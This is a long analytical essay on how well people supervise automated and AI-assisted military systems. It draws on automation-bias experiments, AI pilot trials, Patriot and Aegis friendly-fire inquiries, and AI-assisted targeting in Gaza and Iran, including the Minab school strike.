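In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured behaviour as well as opinion. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After each answer, an AI or a human analyst usually suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change theirs. They also scored each person's background in AI based on a short quiz, their experience with coding and AI products, and how much they had heard about AI.

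People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a middling background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, while people who know slightly more believe they understand it but cannot yet recognise its limits.

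A beginner may also see too few failures. If a system fails in 5 percent of runs, an operator who practises with it ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it fail. A short course could therefore remove a soldier's initial caution without showing her the failures that would give her better-informed reasons to be cautious. This may happen to the Army's new drone specialists with some of the many drones they learn to fly.

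The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the curve suggests. The peak was only five percentage points above the starting level, and the researchers could not randomly assign people's backgrounds in AI. The curve also counts every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice that is right half the time.

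Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that people who knew more about AI used its advice better. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. But this background was general knowledge of AI. None of the 9,000 participants had a chance to acquire a handler's knowledge of one particular system.

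Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets knew more about AI than civilians of similar age and education, and were much better at recognising the aircraft. After adjusting for differences in practice scores and AI background, the researchers estimate that on the easier rounds the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3 percent of the time, and the civilians 18.2 percent. This is encouraging, but the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, and the comparison cannot show that military training caused the difference.

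Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those came with AI advice. That makes about 524 trials with advice of any kind, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues analysed. The experiment shows that cadets resisted bad advice fairly well, but not whether they made enough use of good advice.

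Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The advice was no better, so the description alone swayed them, although it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. An operator who has tested the system herself would have less need of such a description.

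### A robot dog at West Point

During summer training at West Point, researchers gave platoons of cadets a four-legged robot called Spot, in an exercise Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe for the Modern War Institute. About three in four of the 357 cadets had never used a robot in military training. The researchers had a couple of minutes to explain what Spot could do, and deliberately said little about how to use it. Each platoon could then give the robot orders in ordinary speech or ignore it.

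A researcher steered Spot by remote control while it appeared to act by itself, much as a hidden driver steered the robot in Yurkovich's experiment with Marines. This kept Spot's performance more consistent, but it also means that cadets who came to trust Spot were trusting the researcher's judgment.

Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. Several abandoned Spot or kept it only as a backup, but many sent it ahead to scout, and it climbed stairs and helped clear rooms. One cadet recalled that it walked through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty. Even so, most cadets on the raid did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end.

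Other platoons had to push through thick woodland to attack an enemy vehicle. Some of these cadets were enthusiastic about the robot at first, and one compared it to the Terminator. They soon found it noisy, slower than they were and poor at crossing the terrain. One called it "a skittish dog", and they gave up on it.

Segars and Rovira treat the woodland exercise mainly as a failure to maintain trust. It could equally be a success in calibrating trust, since the robot was bad at that job and the cadets stopped relying on it. The cadets could also see why it was failing, and a robot stuck in a bush is much easier to judge than a classifier that mislabels a tractor.

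The published account does not include scores for trust in Spot, the number of platoons that used it, or how often they overruled it. Its evidence is mostly what cadets did and said. The number 357 also overstates the size of the experiment, because the members of a platoon shared one robot and largely followed one leader's decision about it.

The cadets were under some pressure, with a mission to complete, a mock enemy and instructors grading them. But they used Spot mainly for observation, and a platoon could usually wait for its reports. Nobody had to decide in a few seconds whether it should attack. The manufacturer bans weapons on its robots, although the cadets most often asked how much Spot could carry, because they wanted to mount a weapon on it. They also had only minutes of preparation, which was too little to make any of them a handler. The exercise shows how soldiers treat an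 unfamiliar machine, which is useful because many soldiers will probably receive theirs with similarly little preparation.

### AI pilots and the people beside them

Air forces have more experience measuring what an operator does while a machine is in control. On 15 December 2020, the US Air Force flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with an AI co-pilot called ARTUµ. According to Konaev's *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, the AI controlled the sensors and navigation and had the final decision within the team. This single flight shows that the Air Force was willing to hand over those tasks. To learn whether the pilot trusted the AI appropriately, researchers would have needed to see what he did when it was wrong.

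DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme set out to measure pilots' trust in AI directly. In 2021 the agency described flights in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa. The pilot in front carried out an AI's control commands, so the AI seemed to be flying the plane to the pilot in the back. While the pilot in the back managed a wider battle on a screen, sensors recorded where he looked and physical signs of stress. Researchers could then compare how long he spent checking the AI's flying and how long he spent on his own task.

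Attention is a better measure than a questionnaire because it reflects what the pilot does. But it is still ambiguous, since a pilot who seldom looks up may trust the AI or may be busy. Looking up less is an improvement only if the AI can safely go unmonitored. DARPA's description covers the method but not the results, so it doesn't show whether the pilots' attention matched the AI's reliability.

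The programme then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. In April 2024 DARPA and the Air Force announced that an AI had flown the aircraft in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The dogfights took place during a series of 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but they did not have to during the dogfights.

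The absence of overrides is good but limited evidence about the AI's flying. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, having no overrides would show only that the true rate of needed overrides was probably below about 13 percent of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the series, so the flights tested many versions. Safety pilots were there mainly to prevent crashes, and because nobody was firing real weapons, they might have let the AI make tactical mistakes that would matter in war.

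These test pilots may have come closer to being handlers than anyone else in the trials. They worked on one aircraft while engineers repeatedly changed its software, and they could see the results. The tempo was realistic, since the two jets closed to within about 600 metres at very high speed. The opponent was a skilled human, although both sides had to follow safety rules. But no one compared the test pilots with pilots who were new to the system, so it is unclear from these flights how much their familiarity helped.

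In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the AI-controlled X-62A for about an hour. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust such an AI with deciding whether to launch weapons. He had seen it fly well, but that is a different skill from choosing targets. In July 2026, after leaving office, he told Defense News that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft.

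Two prototypes of these aircraft first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, and testing continued into 2026. In October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet. The first flights tested whether the aircraft could fly safely, and the F-22 demonstration tested whether a pilot could send commands to an uncrewed jet. Neither tested whether a pilot busy fighting an enemy would notice that an uncrewed partner had chosen the wrong target.

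Christianson and colleagues recommend that armed forces monitor operators as well as machines, and introduce AI gradually through training before certifying it for operations, much as aircrews already work with regular checks on both pilot and aircraft. If the Air Force did the same with its uncrewed aircraft, it would collect some of the missing evidence, including how pilots' interventions change over months of working with one system. It would have to plant errors in the exercises so that pilots had mistakes to catch even when the aircraft performed well.

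Planted errors would be especially useful in defence against drones. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports a conference panel at which Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, stressed the importance of operators' trust when they have only seconds to respond to a threat. He wants operators to know that the weapon will work, so that "they'll be able to push that button". He also expects people to move gradually out of the loop. An instructor could occasionally send in a friendly drone to check that operators were not pushing the button for everything.

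## Accident reports from supervised air defence

Air-defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades, often with only minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators try to establish what the screen showed, what the crew believed and how long they had to decide. These cases, unlike the experiments, involve real weapons and people who thought they were under attack.

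### A Tornado over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that signals aircraft and gets an automatic reply from friendly ones, but received no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

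The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply. The battery could check encrypted IFF codes but lacked the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working separately from its headquarters. The ministry does not specify the firing mode but describes the launch as the battery crew's decision.

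The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

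The board considered the crew fully trained, but instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that the person who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. But waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real, and their training had not taught them how to tell a real missile from a false alarm.

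### A safeguard that fired a missile

Commanders responded by telling Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. A Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), standby seemed safer because a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

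According to Konaev and colleagues, the F/A-18 shootdown of 2 April began when the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", either not knowing or not remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, his order made the first available launcher fire.

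The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and instead found the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White (named in The Register, 2004). On Hawley's account, then, the computer had reported a missile that did not exist, rather than mistaking White's aircraft for one, and White happened to be near the reported position.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this was unfair because he believed the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what they were trained to do. The safeguard also contributed to the accident, because it gave the order "ready" a different effect in each mode.

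### How the Army came to trust the Patriot

According to Hawley, engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there is more traffic and ambiguity. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on because the Iraqi Scud missiles they had to intercept came too fast for a person to handle each step.

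The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War confident in the Patriot, then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The system's record may not have justified that confidence. Bode and Watts report an official claim that Patriots destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, while a congressional inquiry put the overall figure below 9 percent. Pilots seem to have been warier. Ding writes that they feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Between the two shootdowns in 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, though nobody was hurt.

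After the war, an Army general asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer combines the out-of-the-loop problem with poor training, and it plausibly explains the accidents. When an ambiguous alert interrupts a long quiet period, the crew must work out what is happening in the sky and in the machine at the same time. Their training consists mostly of "rote drills", so the response they know best is the standard procedure, which ends in firing. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

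Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, independently found that the Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and that operators learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force's first change was to require Patriot units to get its permission before every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the change.

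The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. The RAF began checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would cover every kind of IFF failure.

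### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

The Patriot cases fit a simple view of supervision, in which a person should catch the machine's mistakes. In the USS Vincennes case, the crew made the mistake rather than the machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, like an attacking fighter. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to judge for themselves, and they took it for an Iranian F-14. They had four minutes between the airliner appearing on radar and the decision to fire.

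The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft had taken off from an airport that airliners and military aircraft shared. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, although its pilot was probably not listening on those channels. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had decided not to fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, which then killed 37 of his sailors. The Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot.

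The Navy's inquiry and Congress blamed human error, including "scenario fulfilment", in which people ignore evidence that does not fit the attack they expect. The detection-dog handlers who reported alerts beside pieces of red paper may have made a similar mistake. Ding, however, thinks the design of Aegis contributed. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which made Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for adding this information.

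Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew. On this reconstruction, the crew asked about the old number after the computer had reassigned it to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, and so received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Someone may instead have read the airliner's decreasing distance as its altitude.

Supervision therefore has to involve more than correcting a machine's mistakes. A general instruction to be more sceptical of machines might have helped the Patriot crews, who should have doubted the symbols on their screens. The same instruction might have made the Vincennes crew perform worse, because they would have done better to trust the altitude data. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent seven years researching human factors and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

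### The USS Gettysburg

A more recent accident involved both faulty equipment and human misjudgment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the network that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF had been unreliable for weeks. The crew had labelled both jets "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super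 Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the IFF was not working.

A missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of the tracks a crew checks are hostile, and that hostile ones never answer. If only 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer, a silent track is hostile about 92 percent of the time:

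0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

If faults silence half of the friendly aircraft, the figure is only 18 percent:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Vincennes crew both treated silence as a sign of hostility when it had another explanation. The Patriot crew got no IFF reply, and the Vincennes crew got no answer to its radio warnings.

The veto also failed on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Investigators concluded that the ship's captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

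The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The causes listed in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) include too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the crew did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The Navy replaced the captain, started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis. It also found that the IFF problem affected other types of ship.

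The crews in this case and on the Vincennes were in the middle of a fight, so boredom cannot explain either incident. Like the Patriot crews, they had difficulty questioning an ambiguous track when they expected an attack.

Less is known about supervision in other recent shootdowns. Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijani airliner in December 2024, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died. President Putin accepted Russian responsibility the following October, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025), but his admission does not establish what the operators saw or which mode they used.

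Two incidents in 2026 may have involved no ground-based air defences. Officials first blamed Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of three American F-15Es in March, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December in what the military called "incorrect targeting". If these accounts are right, putting a pilot closer to the decision did not prevent either mistake.

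### Is the human's control only nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have made human control of air defence "meaningless" in some situations. They base this on a catalogue of 28 systems and case studies of accidents. They reason, much as Bainbridge did in describing the "ironies of automation", that the jobs left to operators are small but very difficult, because a person has only seconds to judge the output of a system too complex to follow. They also worry that armed forces now accept such weak control as normal, and that this could set a low standard for future autonomous weapons.

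The Patriot cases support this argument well, especially the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the tactical director did not realise he was ordering an attack. The other cases fit less well. The Vincennes crew had four minutes, correct altitude data and the authority to hold fire. Bode and Watts also discuss the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian crew shot down over Tehran in 2020, killing 176 people. The operator had about ten seconds and could not reach his superiors. But Bode and Watts think the Iranian system was probably in manual mode, because its software would not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. The operator had too little time and information, which could also happen with a much less automated weapon.

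They want international law to require that operators understand the situation and how the system chooses targets, and that they can scrutinise its decisions. In a mass missile attack, nobody could scrutinise the decision on every target. Hawley, despite his criticisms, thinks such attacks clearly require a high level of automation, because operators who approve every shot, or supervise too closely, could be overwhelmed. An article in War on the Rocks similarly gives ships' self-defence systems as an example of weapons that can work better without a person in the loop.

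The benefits of automation are harder to document than the accidents. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, but that figure does not show how many attacks automation stopped, or how many a slower crew could have stopped. The disputed Scud figures are another reason for caution. Even so, an incoming missile can kill people before an operator has time to think, so a fair assessment has to count the attacks a slower system would miss.

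Allowing automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, and requiring approval for shots at aircraft, is a compromise that would not fully protect friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported keeping automatic mode away from ordinary air threats. But the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and a false track still led to the shootdown. A force would also need to keep its own aircraft away from the likely paths of interceptors. In a related criticism, the RAF board said that planners had not taken the Patriots' positions into account when they set the Tornado's route.

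### Would a handler have done better?

Hawley's advice resembles Wood's proposal for handlers, although Hawley does not use that word. He wants crews to build trust gradually, learn when to trust the system, and train on "tough cases". The Army's practice of moving operators on before they become proficient would be as much of a problem for handlers.

A handler who had tried to fool the Patriot in training might have discovered that it could mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. She would then have had a specific reason to question the symbol on 23 March. But she would still have lacked the IFF codes and the wider air picture, and could not have known about the fault in the Tornado.

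Familiarity might also have helped the tactical director remember what "ready" did in automatic mode. But he was directing several batteries, so he needed to know the current setting of each one. A display warning him that the order would launch a missile would probably have been more reliable than his memory.

On the Vincennes, longer experience with Aegis might have prevented the altitude error. The ship was the first Aegis cruiser in combat, and Ding cites a *Newsweek* investigation in which a fellow officer said that one tactical officer used his screen to hold sticky notes. Even with more experience, the crew might still have expected an attack. On the Gettysburg, a handler might have known that the IFF was unreliable, but she would also have needed to know the carrier's routines and which aircraft were still in the air.

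The clearest case for giving handlers technical knowledge is a Patriot's failure to stop a Scud in 1991. The missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding explains that the Patriot's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. A handler who worked with those specialists, as Wood proposes, might have known to restart the computer.

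None of this would keep a supervisor alert through a quiet night. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for the job. The Army had not adopted the new training approach that he and others recommended, so the accident record can't be used to compare crews with a handler's preparation to crews without it.

### What the inquiries leave out

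The Patriot and Aegis mostly followed rules that engineers had written. The RAF board could examine the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles and conclude that they were too broad. If a neural network had made the classification, investigators might have found no written criteria to narrow. The difference may have been small for the crew, who saw only a symbol. Bode and Watts report that the Patriot used more than 3.5 million lines of code. The accident reports are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a label they cannot check than of how easily an army could correct a neural network that produced the label.

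Investigators also choose which causes to pursue. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA. He argues that military inquiries tend to avoid the officials who buy weapons, because the officers who staff the inquiries do not want to implicate them.

The inquiries also do not provide an error rate, because uneventful shifts are not investigated. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among the Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, but that is a share of the times the system fired, not of all the aircraft its crews tracked.

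The captain of the frigate USS Sides correctly held his fire on Flight 655 because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The Sides was near the Vincennes and had the same radar data, although it did not have Aegis. His decision is on record because the Vincennes shot the aircraft down by mistake.

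## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, officers reviewed lists of people or places that software had recommended attacking, whereas air-defence crews judge aircraft that are already approaching them. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, and people approved the strikes.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, thinks AI targeting software may be harder to control than a weapon because it affects how people reach a decision, while a fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision somebody has already made. Governments can ban or restrict a missile, but a judgment hidden in a staff process is much harder to regulate.

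### Lavender

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000.

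One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972's description of the staff as a "rubber stamp" and its report that Lavender was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. According to the officers, that figure came from a manual check of several hundred names. After that check, the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

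The Israeli military denied the officers' account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts of how staff used Lavender contradict each other, and outsiders cannot check either because the database and the sample are secret.

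If the officers are right, the main problem with the reviews was that they relied on confirming that the target was male. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list, and this check would have removed few of them. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants and men who shared a name with a fighter. Most of these people would pass a check for sex, however long it took. To catch these errors, a reviewer would have needed different information, such as who was now using a militant's old phone.

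According to the officers, the model made the mistakes, but their commanders had measured the error rate and accepted it. If someone considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed enemy, acting on a label that is right nine times in ten does as much harm as good on average, without counting harm to people near the target.

A supervisor with a veto could have done little in 20 seconds. A handler who had reviewed the several hundred test cases would have known which kinds of people Lavender confused with militants, and could have insisted on a separate check for them. But she would have needed the authority to slow the strikes, and according to this account, her commanders had decided to speed them up.

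### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters, reports a total of 13,500 American strikes and links almost all of them to Maven.

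The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, does much more than the image-recognition project it is named after. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to a Pentagon official cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to strike it. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

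Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts firmly establish that Claude was part of the system, but not that it chose any particular target.

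Reviewers may have had much longer for each target than the 86 seconds implied by a thousand targets in a day, because many targets were fixed sites that the military had listed in advance. Albergotti's sources say that people normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If, hypothetically, 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for two days, they would have had about 29 minutes per target, while five reviewers would have had about seven. The real number of reviewers is not public. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack.

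### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to 175 deaths.

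The school building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the building from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The building had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website.

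An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

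The evidence about Maven's part is weaker than the evidence about the database:

- **Well supported:** An American strike hit a working school that military records still listed as a Revolutionary Guard site. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026).
- **Alleged by people involved in the Pentagon's internal review:** Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much. These people spoke to Bloomberg, whose report EconoTimes summarises.
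- **Unknown:** It is unclear whether an AI model judged the site to be a good target or the software simply retrieved an old entry. Nor is it clear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target.

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and said AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Their account is compatible with the later allegations, because people let the entry go out of date and Maven may then have passed it on to staff who assumed the software had checked it. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, adds that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

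A reviewer who saw only the official entry had little reason to object. Albergotti explains that the changes to the building were subtle unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones, and The Decoder cites a report that the imagery in use was seven years old. But a reviewer could have found the school by searching the internet. The main failure was therefore in the data, though people also failed to correct it or check other sources. The pace probably made this worse, though nobody has shown that reviewers ran out of time on this target. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

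A supervisor could have prevented the strike at the planning stage by refusing any target whose images were more than, say, a year old, or by requiring vetting. A veto minutes before launch would have been much less useful, because the screen would still have shown a naval site.

A handler might have corrected the staff's false belief about Maven. If she had tried to fool it in training, as Wood recommends, she could have entered a dozen former barracks that were now clinics or shops and seen whether it flagged them. She would then have known that Maven did not check for such changes and that somebody had to, though she would not have learned that there was a school in Minab. Knowing this about Maven does not require a feel for how a neural network behaves, and a clear manual might have taught the staff the same thing.

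### Missing findings and new software

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay the Pentagon's findings until after the November elections. O'Connor found that they were still unpublished on 26 November. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision to strike.

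Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

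An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose ten of 1,000 entries are out of date. Reviewers who check each entry against the same database will catch none of them, however carefully they work. Suppose software then compares every entry with recent images and public maps, and flags eight of the ten, along with 5 percent of the 990 up-to-date entries by mistake. Reviewers then have about 58 sites to investigate. At half an hour each, that takes 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 entries.

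Two bad entries would still get through, and automation bias might lead reviewers to examine them less carefully than before because the software had not flagged them. Maven also cannot correct the official database by itself. An analyst may find that a building is a clinic and remove it from one day's list, but if nobody changes the database, the clinic could appear on the next day's.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

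On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war because of a false intelligence report that described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which relied on four unnamed sources. Aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board.

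An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The operation stopped after officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely.

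CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Its account does not establish whether the chatbot invented the nuclear connection, misread a clear document or drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading intelligence. It is also unclear what checks the analyst made, what prompted officials to look again and how much time they had left. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

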